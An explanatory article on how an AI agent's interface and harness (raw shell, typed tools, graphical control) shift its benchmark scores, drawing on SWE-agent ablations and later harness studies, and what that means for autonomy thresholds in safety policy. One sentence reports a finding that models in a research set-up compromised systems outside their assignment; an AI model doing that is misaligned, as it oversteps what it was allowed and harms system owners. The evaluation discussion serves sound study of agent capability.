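# Raw shell, curated tools or graphical control: how the interface changes an AI agent's measured capability, and which one an autonomy threshold should assume

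## What an agent's interface is and why an autonomy test depends on it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action on a computer, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. The agent acts on the computer only through an interface, which may be a command line, a set of purpose-built tools, or a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The same model can do well through one interface and badly through another. This matters for policy when a company or government sets an autonomy threshold, a rule or commitment that takes effect once a model can do some kind of work unaided. Several AI companies' safety policies already contain such thresholds, and whether a model has crossed one depends partly on the interface the testers gave it.

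### The model, the interface and the rest of the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. *Bash tool*, a page in the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how the model can run commands through an ordinary program that the developer writes and controls. If a user asks for a list of the Python files in a folder, for example, the model replies with a structured request containing the command `ls *.py`. The program runs the command and sends back the output, in this case two file names. The model then requests another command or writes its answer. The program also determines whether a command runs, how long it may run, and how much of a long output the model receives.

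That program, with its prompts and its rules, is the harness (many papers call it the scaffold). Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, write an agent as a model plus a harness and then split the harness into six parts:

agent = ⟨M, I_obs, C, L, I_act, S, V⟩

M is the model. The interface consists of I_act, the set of actions the model may take, and I_obs, the form in which results come back. The other four parts are the rest of the harness. C chooses what goes into the model's limited context window at each turn, L is the control loop, S stores files and other state, and V verifies results and enforces permissions.

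Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "agent-computer interface" in *SWE-agent* for their software-repair agent, and they counted the handling of past messages as part of it. Treating that handling separately, as context management, makes it easier to tell what caused a change in score. Their agent's score could depend both on the interface, which shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, and on context management, which shrinks every result older than the last five to a single line.

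*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) removes one element of a harness at a time to show that each is necessary. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, and without tools, the model can neither perceive nor alter anything outside its own text. An evaluation harness is separate software that gives tasks to a finished agent and grades the outcome. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by purpose, since an evaluation harness wraps an agent to test it, while an agent's own harness wraps a model to make it act. The same paper examines the source code of eleven coding agents and finds seven subsystems in a harness, only one of which is tools. Two commercial coding agents running the same model may therefore differ in all seven, so a gap between their results reveals little about the interface.

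### Four families of interface

A raw shell gives an agent one action, running a command line, and returns the printed output and any error messages. It is the smallest interface to build and one of the broadest in what it lets an agent do, because a command line can start almost any program. Mini-SWE-agent, the simplest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, is a loop around a single shell tool, written in about 100 lines of code.

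Curated typed tools, at the other end, are named functions with fixed arguments, such as one that reads a file or one that sends a message. The model can call only the functions on a list that someone has to compile. To test typed tools in a simulated software company, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, had to build 60 of them, 54 for the company's online services and six for files, because the benchmark supplied none for language models. Barbaste and colleagues count 43 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

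Programmatic tool calling keeps the list of functions but lets the model write a short program that calls them. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking 20 employees' expenses against their budgets. With direct calls, the model makes 20 separate requests and reads thousands of expense lines. If it writes a script instead, the script does all 20 lookups and returns only the names of those who overspent.

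The last family is graphical computer use, in which the model receives screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* provides 17 actions, including clicking at pixel coordinates, typing, scrolling and zooming in on part of the screen.

Real systems mix these interface families. Anthropic's introductory example of computer use also gives the model a shell and a file-editing tool, so readers can't tell from the phrase "tested with computer use" whether the model ever needed the mouse.

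### One edit made three ways

A small repair shows how much the interface changes the work. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* uses a 33-line Python file, `primes.py`, that fails to run because line 19 is missing its final colon. The edit-tool row below follows that example. The other two rows are simple equivalents, and the last assumes that the file's icon is on the desktop and opens in an editor where Ctrl+G jumps to a line.

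| Interface | What the model does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | Turn 1: `cat -n primes.py`<br>Turn 2: `sed -i '19s/$/:/' primes.py`<br>Turn 3: `python primes.py` | The file with line numbers<br>Nothing<br>The program's output, or an error message |
| Edit tool | Turn 1: view the file<br>Turn 2: replace the old line with the new one | The file with line numbers<br>Confirmation of a replacement at exactly one location |
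| Mouse and keyboard | Turn 1: take a screenshot<br>Turn 2: double-click the file, take a screenshot<br>Turn 3: press Ctrl+G, type 19, press Return, press End, type a colon, press Ctrl+S, take a screenshot | A picture of the desktop<br>"OK", then a picture of the editor<br>"OK" six times, then a picture of the editor |

The weak point of the shell version is that the shell prints nothing after turn 2. The `sed` command adds a colon to line 19 whatever that line contains. If the model had written 18 by mistake, it would have broken a good line, and the shell would still have printed nothing. The model would find the error only if it ran the program or looked at the file again. Longer edits are worse. Yang and colleagues point out that changing several lines with `sed` is awkward and can have side effects that are hard to notice, while the usual alternative is to rewrite the whole file for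 a minor change. A capable model can reduce the risk by putting the edit and a check in one command. Current models do combine commands. In the shell-only runs of Mak and colleagues, the median call on the simulated-company tasks contained four commands.

The edit tool catches the most likely mistakes. The old text has to match the file exactly, including its indentation. If it matches nowhere, or in more than one place, the tool should change nothing and return an explanatory error. But a success message confirms only that the text was replaced, so a model that typed a semicolon instead of the colon would still receive one. The tool also can't run programs, and in Anthropic's example the model finishes by telling the user that the code should now work, without having tried it. SWE-agent's edit command made undetected errors less likely by checking the syntax of each edit, discarding edits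 with errors and displaying the updated lines.

Mouse and keyboard control brings hazards that text interfaces lack, because typed characters go to whichever part of the screen has keyboard focus. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) gave models a full programming editor to operate by sight. It recorded models typing into a search bar instead of the file, clicking beside the icon they wanted, getting the indentation wrong, and repeating an action that had just failed. Those models date from early 2025, so how often they made these errors is now only of historical interest. But keystrokes still go to whatever has focus, and an "OK" from the harness means only that it sent the keystroke. Anthropic still warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

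Some failures in graphical control come from the harness rather than the model. Harnesses usually shrink screenshots before sending them, so the model's coordinates refer to the smaller image. If the developer forgets to scale them back up, clicks land in the wrong place, which is why Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats click accuracy as the foundation of everything else. The record of such a run looks just like that of a model that cannot click accurately.

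The number of steps also depends on how many actions the harness accepts per turn. The graphical version takes ten actions, which means ten turns if the harness accepts one at a time. Anthropic's current tool lets the model send several at once, which reduces the total to three turns. Aggarwal and Welleck stopped each attempt after 20 steps. Under a cap like that, editing one colon could use half the available steps.

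### Reach and ease

The example mixes two effects that a test needs to separate. One is reach, which is whether any sequence of actions through the interface could complete the task. The edit tool cannot run a program, so it cannot complete a task that requires a test run. Anthropic's shell tool cannot operate graphical applications or any command that waits for a person to type. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with agents in regulated settings, describes the choice of tools as the most direct control over an agent's agency. It counts a new tool as increasing agency only if the tool expands the outcomes the agent can bring about.

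The other effect is ease, or how reliably a particular model does what the interface makes possible. Changing the interface can increase reach while reducing ease, or the reverse. A desktop with a terminal window has at least the reach of a shell, since the agent can click on the terminal and type. Aggarwal and Welleck similarly argue that an agent in their environment can in principle do anything a person could do by typing and clicking, but their models had trouble editing files that way.

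Reach can be settled without a model, by asking whether a competent person limited to the same actions and the same returned information could finish the job. Training doesn't change reach, since an edit tool can't run a program however the model using it was trained. Ease has to be measured, and it changes from one generation of models to the next. Yang and colleagues argued that models might find human interfaces hard because shell commands have dozens of options and because a model has to process all the irrelevant output that a person would skim past. Those claims are about the models of 2024, and training could make them less true.

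The budget somewhat blurs the line between tasks that are impossible through an interface and tasks that are only hard, since a task that takes ten thousand clicks is out of reach for an agent allowed a hundred. A score of zero on an impossible task is no evidence about the model, while a score on a hard one is some evidence, though only about that model with that interface. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that a model can look competent in one scaffold and helpless in another because the available actions and observations differ, even though its capability is the same. That seems right when the interface makes a task impossible, but a little too strong when it only makes the task harder, because coping with a clumsy interface is itself a skill that some models have more of than others.

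### A score has four inputs

It helps to write the dependence out. Let M be the model, I the interface, T the set of tasks and b the budget of steps, tokens, time or money. Then

S(M, I, T, b) = the average, over tasks t in T, of the probability that M completes t through I within b.

A task that can't be done through the interface I contributes zero, whatever the model M is. The inputs also affect one another. For example, on current Claude models, describing the edit tool adds 974 tokens to a request and describing the shell adds 325, so the interface uses some of the budget before any work begins.

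The formula treats the rest of the harness as a constant, which is true only if the testers keep it constant. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use a broader version, B(M, H), in which the second input is the whole harness H. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) likewise recommends reporting results for the pair of model and harness, under a stated task environment, resource budget and protocol. It also cites a preliminary OpenAI finding, about conduct rather than skill, that a model's measured tendency to compromise systems outside its assignment can fall more than 100-fold when the production harness and system prompt replace the research set-up.

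Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. A threshold set at 50% would therefore have applied to the model when tested in Claude Code but not in the standardized harness. For comparison, the top six models on that leaderboard were only 4.9 points apart when all of them used the standardized harness. It is impossible to say how much of Opus 4.5's 9.5-point difference came from the interface, because the two harnesses also differ in how they manage context and execute code. Mak and colleagues come closer to isolating the interface's effect by varying the tools while keeping the model, task text, base prompt and stopping rules the same, with extra instructions only where an interface needs them.

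A threshold on "the model" therefore has to either fix the other three inputs or range over them. If it fixes them, a model crosses the line when S(M, I*, T*, b*) reaches some value θ for one named interface, task set and budget. If it ranges over them, it could use the highest score that M reaches through any interface in a stated class. Fixing the inputs makes results comparable between companies, but Zhang and colleagues note that a ranking made with a fixed harness holds only for that harness. Taking the maximum comes closer to what people usually mean by "can", but the result then depends on how hard the testers looked for a better interface. No standard correction converts one kind of score into the other, because the same change of harness helps some models more than others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a harness that makes the model check its own work, which should most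 help a model that is often confidently wrong.

### Why a rule about tools needs a test of autonomy

Some proposals for governing AI would keep systems as tools and limit how far they may act on their own. Enforcing such a rule requires a way to tell when a system is no longer just a tool, and a developer's description of the product is weak evidence. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators require pre-deployment tests tied to standardized levels of agency, much like crash tests for cars. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) suggests that developers declare which actions an agent may take and how many it may take in a row before a person has to step in.

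The second proposal shows how easily a rule can come to depend on the interface. The expense check for 20 employees takes at least 20 actions when the model calls a lookup tool directly, but only one when it writes a script. A cap of ten actions would stop the agent only in the first case, though the work and the consequences are the same in both.

Limits imposed by an interface are also easy to remove. If a model can call only six approved functions, that limit comes from the harness, and whoever controls the model can quickly move it to a different one. A test run through those six functions measures the product as sold, while a test run through an unrestricted shell or a full desktop may be closer to what the model could do under someone else's control. Anyone setting a threshold for what a model can do "on its own" has to choose between these tests or say how to combine them. Which interface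 should a standardized test of autonomy assume, and how exactly should the standard describe it?

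## How SWE-agent's file viewer, search and edit commands raised scores in 2024

SWE-agent is an early and clear case of an interface changing a model's score. In 2024 Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the leading models, a set of commands they had designed for it. They compared its score with the same model's score using an ordinary Linux shell, then removed or altered parts of the interface one at a time to see how much each mattered.

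The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from the GitHub pages of 12 popular Python packages. The agent receives the package's code and the text of the report or request, and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. The interface experiments used SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that focuses on self-contained bug fixes. Each attempt had a budget of $4. If the money ran out, the harness submitted whatever edits the model had made.

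### Designing for a model instead of a person

The approach came from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software and how to design it for them. Yang and colleagues argued that language models are a new category of user with its own needs. Human programmers work faster in an editor that highlights errors and lets them jump between files. The models of 2024 could not see well enough to operate such an editor, but error checking and navigation could still help them if the results came as text.

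A researcher in human-computer interaction would watch people use a program. The SWE-agent team instead read through the model's attempts at a separate set of development tasks, looked for the places where it got into difficulty, and changed the interface to suit. They drew four design principles from this work:

- Commands should be simple, with few options and short documentation.
- A common operation, such as an edit, should take as few commands as possible.
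- Feedback should tell the model the current state of its files without unnecessary detail.
- Guardrails should catch common mistakes early, because models often struggled to recover from them.

Packing an operation into one command mattered more because SWE-agent's prompt instructed the model to issue only one command per turn. An edit that took four shell commands therefore took four turns, each adding to the model's context.

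### What each part replaced

One recorded attempt shows the commands working together. A user had reported that the Python library `requests` turned the binary string `b'GET'` into the literal text `"b'GET'"`, so web servers answered "not found". GPT-4 Turbo located the file `sessions.py` with a search command and opened it, which displayed the first 100 of its 671 lines. It searched the file for the function the user had blamed, found it on line 428, jumped there and replaced that line with four new ones. It then wrote a short script to test the fix, ran the script, deleted it and submitted the change, using ten commands in total. The fix passed the tests, although the maintainers' version was neater because it used a helper function that the library already had.

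Through a plain shell, the model had two poor ways of finding the right file. It could go from folder to folder, listing and printing the contents, which used many turns and often turned up nothing useful. Or it could use `grep`, the standard text-search command, which may return thousands of lines if the search term is common. SWE-agent's three search commands look for a file name, for text in one file, or for text in a whole directory, and they return at most 50 results. If there are more, the model gets only a suggestion to search for something more specific, and has to use another turn to do so. The directory search lists only the files that contain a match, without the surrounding text. According to Princeton NLP's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, the project's short summary of the design, showing more context confused the model.

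SWE-agent's file viewer replaced `cat`, the shell command that prints an entire file. Most of a long file has nothing to do with the bug, and printing all of it could fill the model's context. A model can use another shell command to print only lines 1 to 100, but to read on it has to write the command again with the next range, which it may miscalculate. The viewer stores the current position, so the model can scroll without working out a range, and it can also jump to any line. The viewer displays 100 numbered lines at a time and shows how many lines are above and below them.

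Those line numbers also make editing easier. The edit command takes a first line, a last line and the replacement text, so the model can copy the numbers from the screen. With `sed`, GPT-4 Turbo struggled to work out the right arguments, and it needed further turns to check each edit because the command didn't display the result. SWE-agent displays the changed part of the file straight after each edit.

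The syntax check addresses a more damaging failure, in which a model would make a faulty edit, such as one with the wrong indentation, and then edit the same lines repeatedly to try to repair them. After each edit, SWE-agent runs an error-checking program called flake8 to look for a short list of faults, including bad indentation and undefined names. If the edit has introduced one, SWE-agent undoes it and shows the model the error, the edit as it would have looked, and the original code. During development, the team tried leaving out parts of this message. The model might misdiagnose its mistake if the message didn't name the error, and it was more likely to send the same edit again if the message didn't show the failed one.

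The check limited the damage from bad edits, but the model still made them often and had trouble recovering. In 51.7% of the 2,294 tasks, the model made at least one edit that the check rejected. Its chance of eventually getting an edit accepted started at 90.5% but fell to 57.2% after a single rejection. The check also forces some changes into a fixed order. If a model deletes an argument from the first line of a function while the code below still uses it, the check rejects the edit. The model has to change the code below first, or change everything in a single edit.

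The remaining parts of the interface affect what the model reads. A plain log of a session keeps every output, including views of code that the model has since rewritten. SWE-agent collapses all but the last five outputs to single lines such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)", so the model still has a record of what it did. The team counted this context management as part of the interface, although it adds no command. SWE-agent also prints a message when a command succeeds without output, because GPT-4 Turbo tended to run extra commands to check whether anything had happened. Before each task, the model also reads a demonstration, the full record of a successful attempt at a different task. Yang and colleagues thought it mainly taught the model to write commands in the right format.

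### What happened when parts were removed

With the full interface, GPT-4 Turbo solved 54 of the 300 tasks (18.0%). The table shows its score after each change to that set-up, with task counts calculated from the percentages.

| Change to the full interface | Score | Tasks solved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 54 | |
| No edit command | 10.3% | 31 | −7.7 |
| Search that shows matches one by one | 12.0% | 36 | −6.0 |
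| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 38 | −5.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | 43 | −3.7 |
| Edit command without syntax check | 15.0% | 45 | −3.0 |
| Full history of outputs | 15.0% | 45 | −3.0 |
| No special search commands | 15.7% | 47 | −2.3 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | 49 | −1.7 |

Removing the edit command lowered the score most, to 10.3%. This makes sense because, from the fifth turn onwards, the model's two most frequent actions were editing a file and running Python, usually in alternation, so any difficulty with editing recurred. The score was also slightly below the 11.0% that GPT-4 Turbo reached with only a shell and a demonstration, so the viewer and search commands seem to have helped very little when the model still had to edit through the shell.

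The one-by-one search tool copied the way people search in editors such as Vim and VSCode. It showed a single match with the lines around it and moved to the next when the model typed `next`. People stop once they have seen enough, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget or fill its context. It solved 36 tasks with this tool, compared with 47 when it had no special search tool and used `grep`. Testers therefore can't assume that giving a model more tools will raise its score. The loss would probably have been smaller with a larger budget, since a model that reads every match eventually reaches the right one.

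The viewer results support the same conclusion. The score fell by 3.7 points when the viewer showed only 30 lines and by 5.3 points when it showed the whole file.

The separate losses from removing the edit command and the search commands total 10.0 points, yet the full interface beat a shell with a demonstration by only 7.0. The parts evidently overlap or depend on each other, so the rows should not be added up, and no row measures what a part would contribute on its own.

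Many of the failures were also ones that no interface could fix. The team had another model, GPT-4o, sort the failed attempts by cause. In 52.0% of them, the agent wrote a fix that was wrong or too narrow, which is mostly a matter of programming skill. In another 23.4%, it got stuck in a series of failing edits, even with the syntax check. These shares are rough, since the team compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on only 15 attempts and agreed with 87% of them.

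### Taking apart the 10.7-point gain

The paper's best-known comparison is between SWE-agent's 12.5% on the full benchmark and the previous best of 3.8%, but it provides little evidence about interfaces because the two systems differed in other ways. The earlier system retrieved some relevant files and had the model write a fix in one pass, without running anything, so it was not an agent. It also used Claude 3 Opus, while SWE-agent used GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 1.3% with the earlier method.

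The figure that does concern the interface is a gain of 10.7 points over an agent with only a shell. It comes from SWE-bench Lite, where SWE-agent scored 18.0% and the shell agent 7.33%. But SWE-agent had a demonstration in that comparison and the shell agent did not. Yang and colleagues also reported the other two combinations, which allows a fairer comparison:

| | With demonstration | Without demonstration |
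|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Shell only | 11.0% | 7.33% |
| Gap | 7.0 points | 9.0 points |

The interface added 7.0 points (21 tasks) when both agents had a demonstration and about 9.0 points (27 tasks) when neither did. The headline gain of 10.7 points is larger because it also includes the 3.7 points that a demonstration added to the shell agent's score, so about a third of it did not come from the special commands. The conference version of the paper also reports a 64% relative increase, but Yang and colleagues calculated that from the stronger baseline of 11.0%. The two figures therefore refer to different shell agents, which is not obvious from the numbers alone.

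The demonstration raised the shell agent's score by 3.7 points and SWE-agent's by 1.7. This fits the principle that simple commands reduce the need for examples, although the difference is only six tasks.

Even the 7.0 points may overstate the effect of the commands. SWE-agent's score includes the benefit of collapsing old outputs, without which it scored 15.0%. If the shell agent kept its full history, the comparable gap is 4.0 points. SWE-agent's prompt also contained practical tips, which the team wrote after watching the model fail on development tasks. One tip was that a command that had failed once would fail again unless it was changed. The team found such tips surprisingly effective. The team counted the prompt as part of the interface, but the tips are separate from the commands.

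SWE-agent's higher score did not require much more spending. Its solved tasks cost an average of $1.67 each, against $1.46 for the shell agent with a demonstration. The team doubted that a larger budget would have raised the score much, because SWE-agent submitted 93% of its successful fixes before the budget ran out, and its unsuccessful attempts tended to be longer and more expensive than its successful ones.

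SWE-agent's special commands are scripts that run inside a shell, and the model could still use ordinary commands such as `grep` and `ls`. In principle, then, the shell agent could have done anything that SWE-agent did, and the special commands raised the score only by making the work easier. A tester who had seen only the shell agent's score would have underestimated what GPT-4 Turbo could do with an improved interface.

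### An interface fitted to the models of early 2024

The team fitted the interface to GPT-4 Turbo. They settled the main design by watching the agent work on a few hand-picked development tasks, then tried different settings on 37 others, with five attempts at each. Doubling the viewer's window from 100 lines to 200, with the other chosen settings unchanged, cut GPT-4 Turbo's score from 15.1% to 10.8%. The same change affected Claude 3 Opus much less, lowering its score from 8.1% to 7.1%. Claude 3 Opus also scored 8.1% with a 200-line window and a full history when its output was slightly more random.

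Yang and colleagues described the interface as portable because Claude 3 Opus solved 10.5% of the full benchmark with it. That result shows that a second model could use the commands, but not how much they helped, because the team ran the shell-only agent with just GPT-4 Turbo. The shell agent was adapted from an earlier system called InterCode and probably had much less tuning than SWE-agent. The same work on the shell agent's prompt might have narrowed the gap between the two agents' scores.

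Chance is a less likely explanation for the main result, a gap of 7 points, because scores varied far less than that between runs. Six runs of the full SWE-agent set-up on the 300 tasks scored between 17.33% and 18.67%, with a mean of 17.94%. The team concluded that the average was fairly stable, although results on individual tasks could change considerably from run to run. The smaller differences between versions of the interface are less certain, especially the 1.7 points for the demonstration, because the repeated runs covered only the full set-up.

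Models have changed since then. SWE-bench (2025) recalled that building an agent at the time meant working around a lot of silly behaviour. Models would rerun exactly the same command after it failed, assume that a command had never run if it printed nothing, and get the spacing wrong in their edits. SWE-agent addressed these problems with its tips, its message for silent commands and its syntax check, respectively. The gain came from matching tools to specific weaknesses, so a model without those weaknesses has less to gain from the same tools.

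The 2024 experiments are good evidence that an interface can change a score by several points while the model stays the same, but they don't show how large the effect is now. The SWE-agent team now says, in its description of the shell-only mini-SWE-agent, that much of the special tooling is no longer needed. On SWE-bench Verified, a different selection of the benchmark's tasks, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, so a better interface could add at most three points.

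## Why strong models now do as well with only a shell

Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a harness with no file viewer, search command or edit command. The SWE-agent team built it to see whether a far simpler agent would work nearly as well now that models had improved. It does for the strongest models, at least for repairing code. But some capable models still score 10 or even 20 points lower when they have only a shell, and much of the difference seems to come from how their developers trained them.

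### One tool and a growing transcript

The only tool in mini-SWE-agent is bash. According to the project's own description, *Nano SWE Agent*, the often-quoted figure of 100 lines of code covers only the part that runs the loop. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) puts the agent at about 9,000 lines.

mini-SWE-agent runs every command in a new process, so if the model changes folder in one command, it has to do so again in the next. SWE-agent's viewer kept track of the open file and the current line. The mini-SWE-agent team accepts the inconvenience because independent commands make the agent more stable and easier to run in large numbers of isolated containers. mini-SWE-agent also keeps every old output in full, whereas SWE-agent collapsed them. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which compares three harnesses, points out that the attempt stops if the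 conversation outgrows the model's context window.

This simplicity made the agent useful for comparing models. The original SWE-bench leaderboard accepted any system, from simple loops to products that made several attempts at each task and reviewed them, so a high rank might reflect a good model or a good harness. SWE-bench therefore added a bash-only leaderboard, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent and is now the default view of its Verified tasks. The maintainers say they do not tune the set-up for higher scores and make only general fixes and clarifications to the prompt. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with harder diagnoses and longer code changes, also runs its models in mini-SWE-agent.

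Even "bash only" can refer to more than one interface. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracts the command from the model's ordinary text, while version 2 has the model send it as a structured tool call. Version 1 also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to zero where possible, and version 2 leaves it at the default. SWE-bench warns that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

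By September 2026, Vals AI also listed DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% in mini-SWE-agent. It has since archived the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The scores show that a shell is enough for nearly all of these tasks, though perhaps partly because the models had already seen some of the answers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported flawed tests and signs that the tasks had leaked into training data. A model that has memorized a fix only has to find the right file and enter the fix, which is easy through almost any interface. The benchmark may therefore understate how much the interface matters on unfamiliar code.

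### The same harness with and without its tools

A model that scores well with only a shell might still score higher with better tools. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, using a single harness that they wrote from scratch so that they could change one component at a time.

The full version gave the model bash and seven typed tools for reading, writing and editing files, listing folders, finding files by name, searching their contents and fetching web pages. The bash-only version removed the typed tools and changed the instructions to match. Both versions kept a tool for updating a written plan and another for recalling old outputs, which no model used in these runs. Both also had the same control loop, 128,000-token context window, method of compressing old messages and 300-step limit.

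They tested Nvidia's Nemotron-3 at three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral AI's Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion). Each model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which involve completing a whole job on the command line. They checked significance with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one version solved and the other did not, to judge whether the split is too uneven to be chance. They also corrected for the number of comparisons.

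| Benchmark and model | Full tools | Bash only | Difference in points | Significant | Cost per task, full tools → bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | | | | | |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | −15.0 | Yes | $0.09 → $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | −1.6 | No | $0.34 → $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | +3.6 | Yes | $2.33 → $1.11 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | −23.2 | Yes | $3.14 → $1.72 |
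| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | | | | | |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.5% | 3.4% | −10.1 | Yes | $0.14 → $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 23.6% | −4.5 | No | $0.28 → $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 44.9% | 50.6% | +5.6 | No | $2.43 → $1.70 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 37.1% | 43.8% | +6.7 | No | $2.22 → $2.75 |

The results within the Nemotron family are consistent with better models needing less help. Without the typed tools, the smallest model lost more than half its score on SWE-bench, the middle one lost little, and the largest did slightly better and cost half as much. Mistral doesn't fit this pattern, because it had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models with the full tools, solving 343 tasks, but solved 116 fewer without them. On Terminal-Bench, removing the tools seemed to help it.

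Individually, the Terminal-Bench gains are weak evidence. Mistral's gain of 6.7 points amounts to six tasks, and the largest Nemotron's gain of 5.6 points amounts to five. Fan and colleagues ran each set-up only once per task, and they base their Terminal-Bench conclusions on the consistent direction of the results rather than on individual results. The largest Nemotron's gain of 3.6 points on SWE-bench is statistically significant but modest. Turning off the planning tool while keeping the typed tools raised its score by 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

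Removing the tools also removed some checks. The typed file tools blocked changes to any file the model had not read, tracked changes, and looked for errors after each edit to a Python file, but edits made through bash had none of these safeguards. Fan and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of the complete interface, including its instructions and checks. That is the relevant comparison for a tester choosing between two ready-made interfaces, but it doesn't show which part made the difference. The automatic error check could account for some of the smallest model's loss, since a similar check raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 3.0 points in SWE-agent.

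### Missing tools and bundled commands

The smallest Nemotron often failed before its skill at shell commands could matter. It kept calling file-reading, file-editing and other tools it had learned to use in training, although the bash-only harness didn't have them. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Its cost per task was very low because its runs ended early. Some of them might have succeeded if the harness had answered each bad call with a reminder and let the run continue, so the score of 3.4% partly reflects how this harness handled the mistake.

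The largest Nemotron showed the opposite pattern. A shell command can contain a whole script, so a model that writes scripts reliably can change a function, run the tests and print the failures in one turn. With typed tools, the same work takes several calls. On SWE-bench, this model made 32% fewer calls with only bash, and the median size of the largest edit in a run rose from 18 lines to 54. It also went back to files it had already edited 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6. Each call resends the conversation so far, which helps explain how making about a third fewer calls could halve the cost.

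However, a drop in repeat edits doesn't by itself show skill. Repeat edits fell for all four models, including the smallest, which made almost none because so many of its runs ended early. On SWE-bench, the middle Nemotron averaged 101 turns with only bash, up from 77, and scored nearly the same. Combining several steps into one shell command helps a model only if those combined commands usually succeed.

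With only bash, Mistral ended 32.8% of its SWE-bench runs without editing any file, which guaranteed failure, compared with 1.2% with the full tools. Among the runs in which it did edit a file, it solved about 68% with bash and about 69% with the full tools. This suggests that its main problem with bash was getting to an edit at all. It doesn't prove that its shell edits were just as good, because the tasks in which it made an edit through bash may have been easier.

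When Mistral had the full set of tools, it sent 71.9% of its actions through bash on Terminal-Bench and 40.4% on SWE-bench. Fan and colleagues conclude that Mistral relies on dedicated read, search and edit tools in a code repository, and on the shell when the task looks like command-line work. This suggests that the same model can be good with a shell on one kind of task and poor with it on another.

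Reasoning before acting may also make a bare shell easier to use. When Liu and Han turned off extended thinking in a small Qwen model, its successes in the shell-only mini-SWE-agent fell from 28 to 18 out of 90 attempts, while its results in two harnesses with typed tools barely changed. This is weak evidence because it comes from one comparison on 45 tasks.

### Habits learned in training

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested how well a model that has learned to work through one harness works through another. They used software that translates messages between a harness and a model other than the one it expects. They ran several models with about 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses, including mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

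Four of the models had extra training, called fine-tuning, on records of agents solving software tasks. Developers of open models collect most of these records in OpenHands, and two of the four models were fine-tuned only on OpenHands records. The table lists each fine-tuned model below the model it started from. The OpenHands scores for the fine-tuned models and the second starting model are published figures.

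| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0% | 8.0% | 21.0 |
| SWE-Lego (trained in OpenHands) | 52.6% | 37.6% | 15.0 |
| SERA (trained elsewhere) | 54.2% | 26.4% | 27.8 |
| Nex-N1 (trained on mixed formats) | 50.5% | 15.6% | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 14.0% | 11.2 |
| Nebius (trained in OpenHands) | 49.7% | 20.4% | 29.3 |

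The Nebius model shows the pattern most clearly. It lost 29.3 points, more than half its score, when it moved from the harness it was trained in to a bare shell. A tester who used only the shell would have measured 20.4%, although the model can solve about half the tasks in its training harness.

In Thangarajah and colleagues' results, fine-tuning usually raised scores in typed-tool harnesses by more than it raised them in the shell. The Nebius model, for instance, gained 24.5 points in OpenHands and only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that fine-tuning causes the divergence and that the starting models score comparably in all four harnesses. Qwen3-32B was already bad with a shell before any fine-tuning, dropping from 29.0% to 8.0%. Every fine-tuned model also did better in mini-SWE-agent than the model it came from, and SWE-Lego improved even more there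 than in OpenHands.

In one case, training lowered a model's score in a third harness, OpenCode, where SWE-Lego scored 8.4% and its starting model had scored 18.4%. SWE-Lego had learned to write tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read, so in most runs the harness found no action to carry out. We can infer a formatting mismatch from a low score of this kind, but almost nothing about the model's ability to program.

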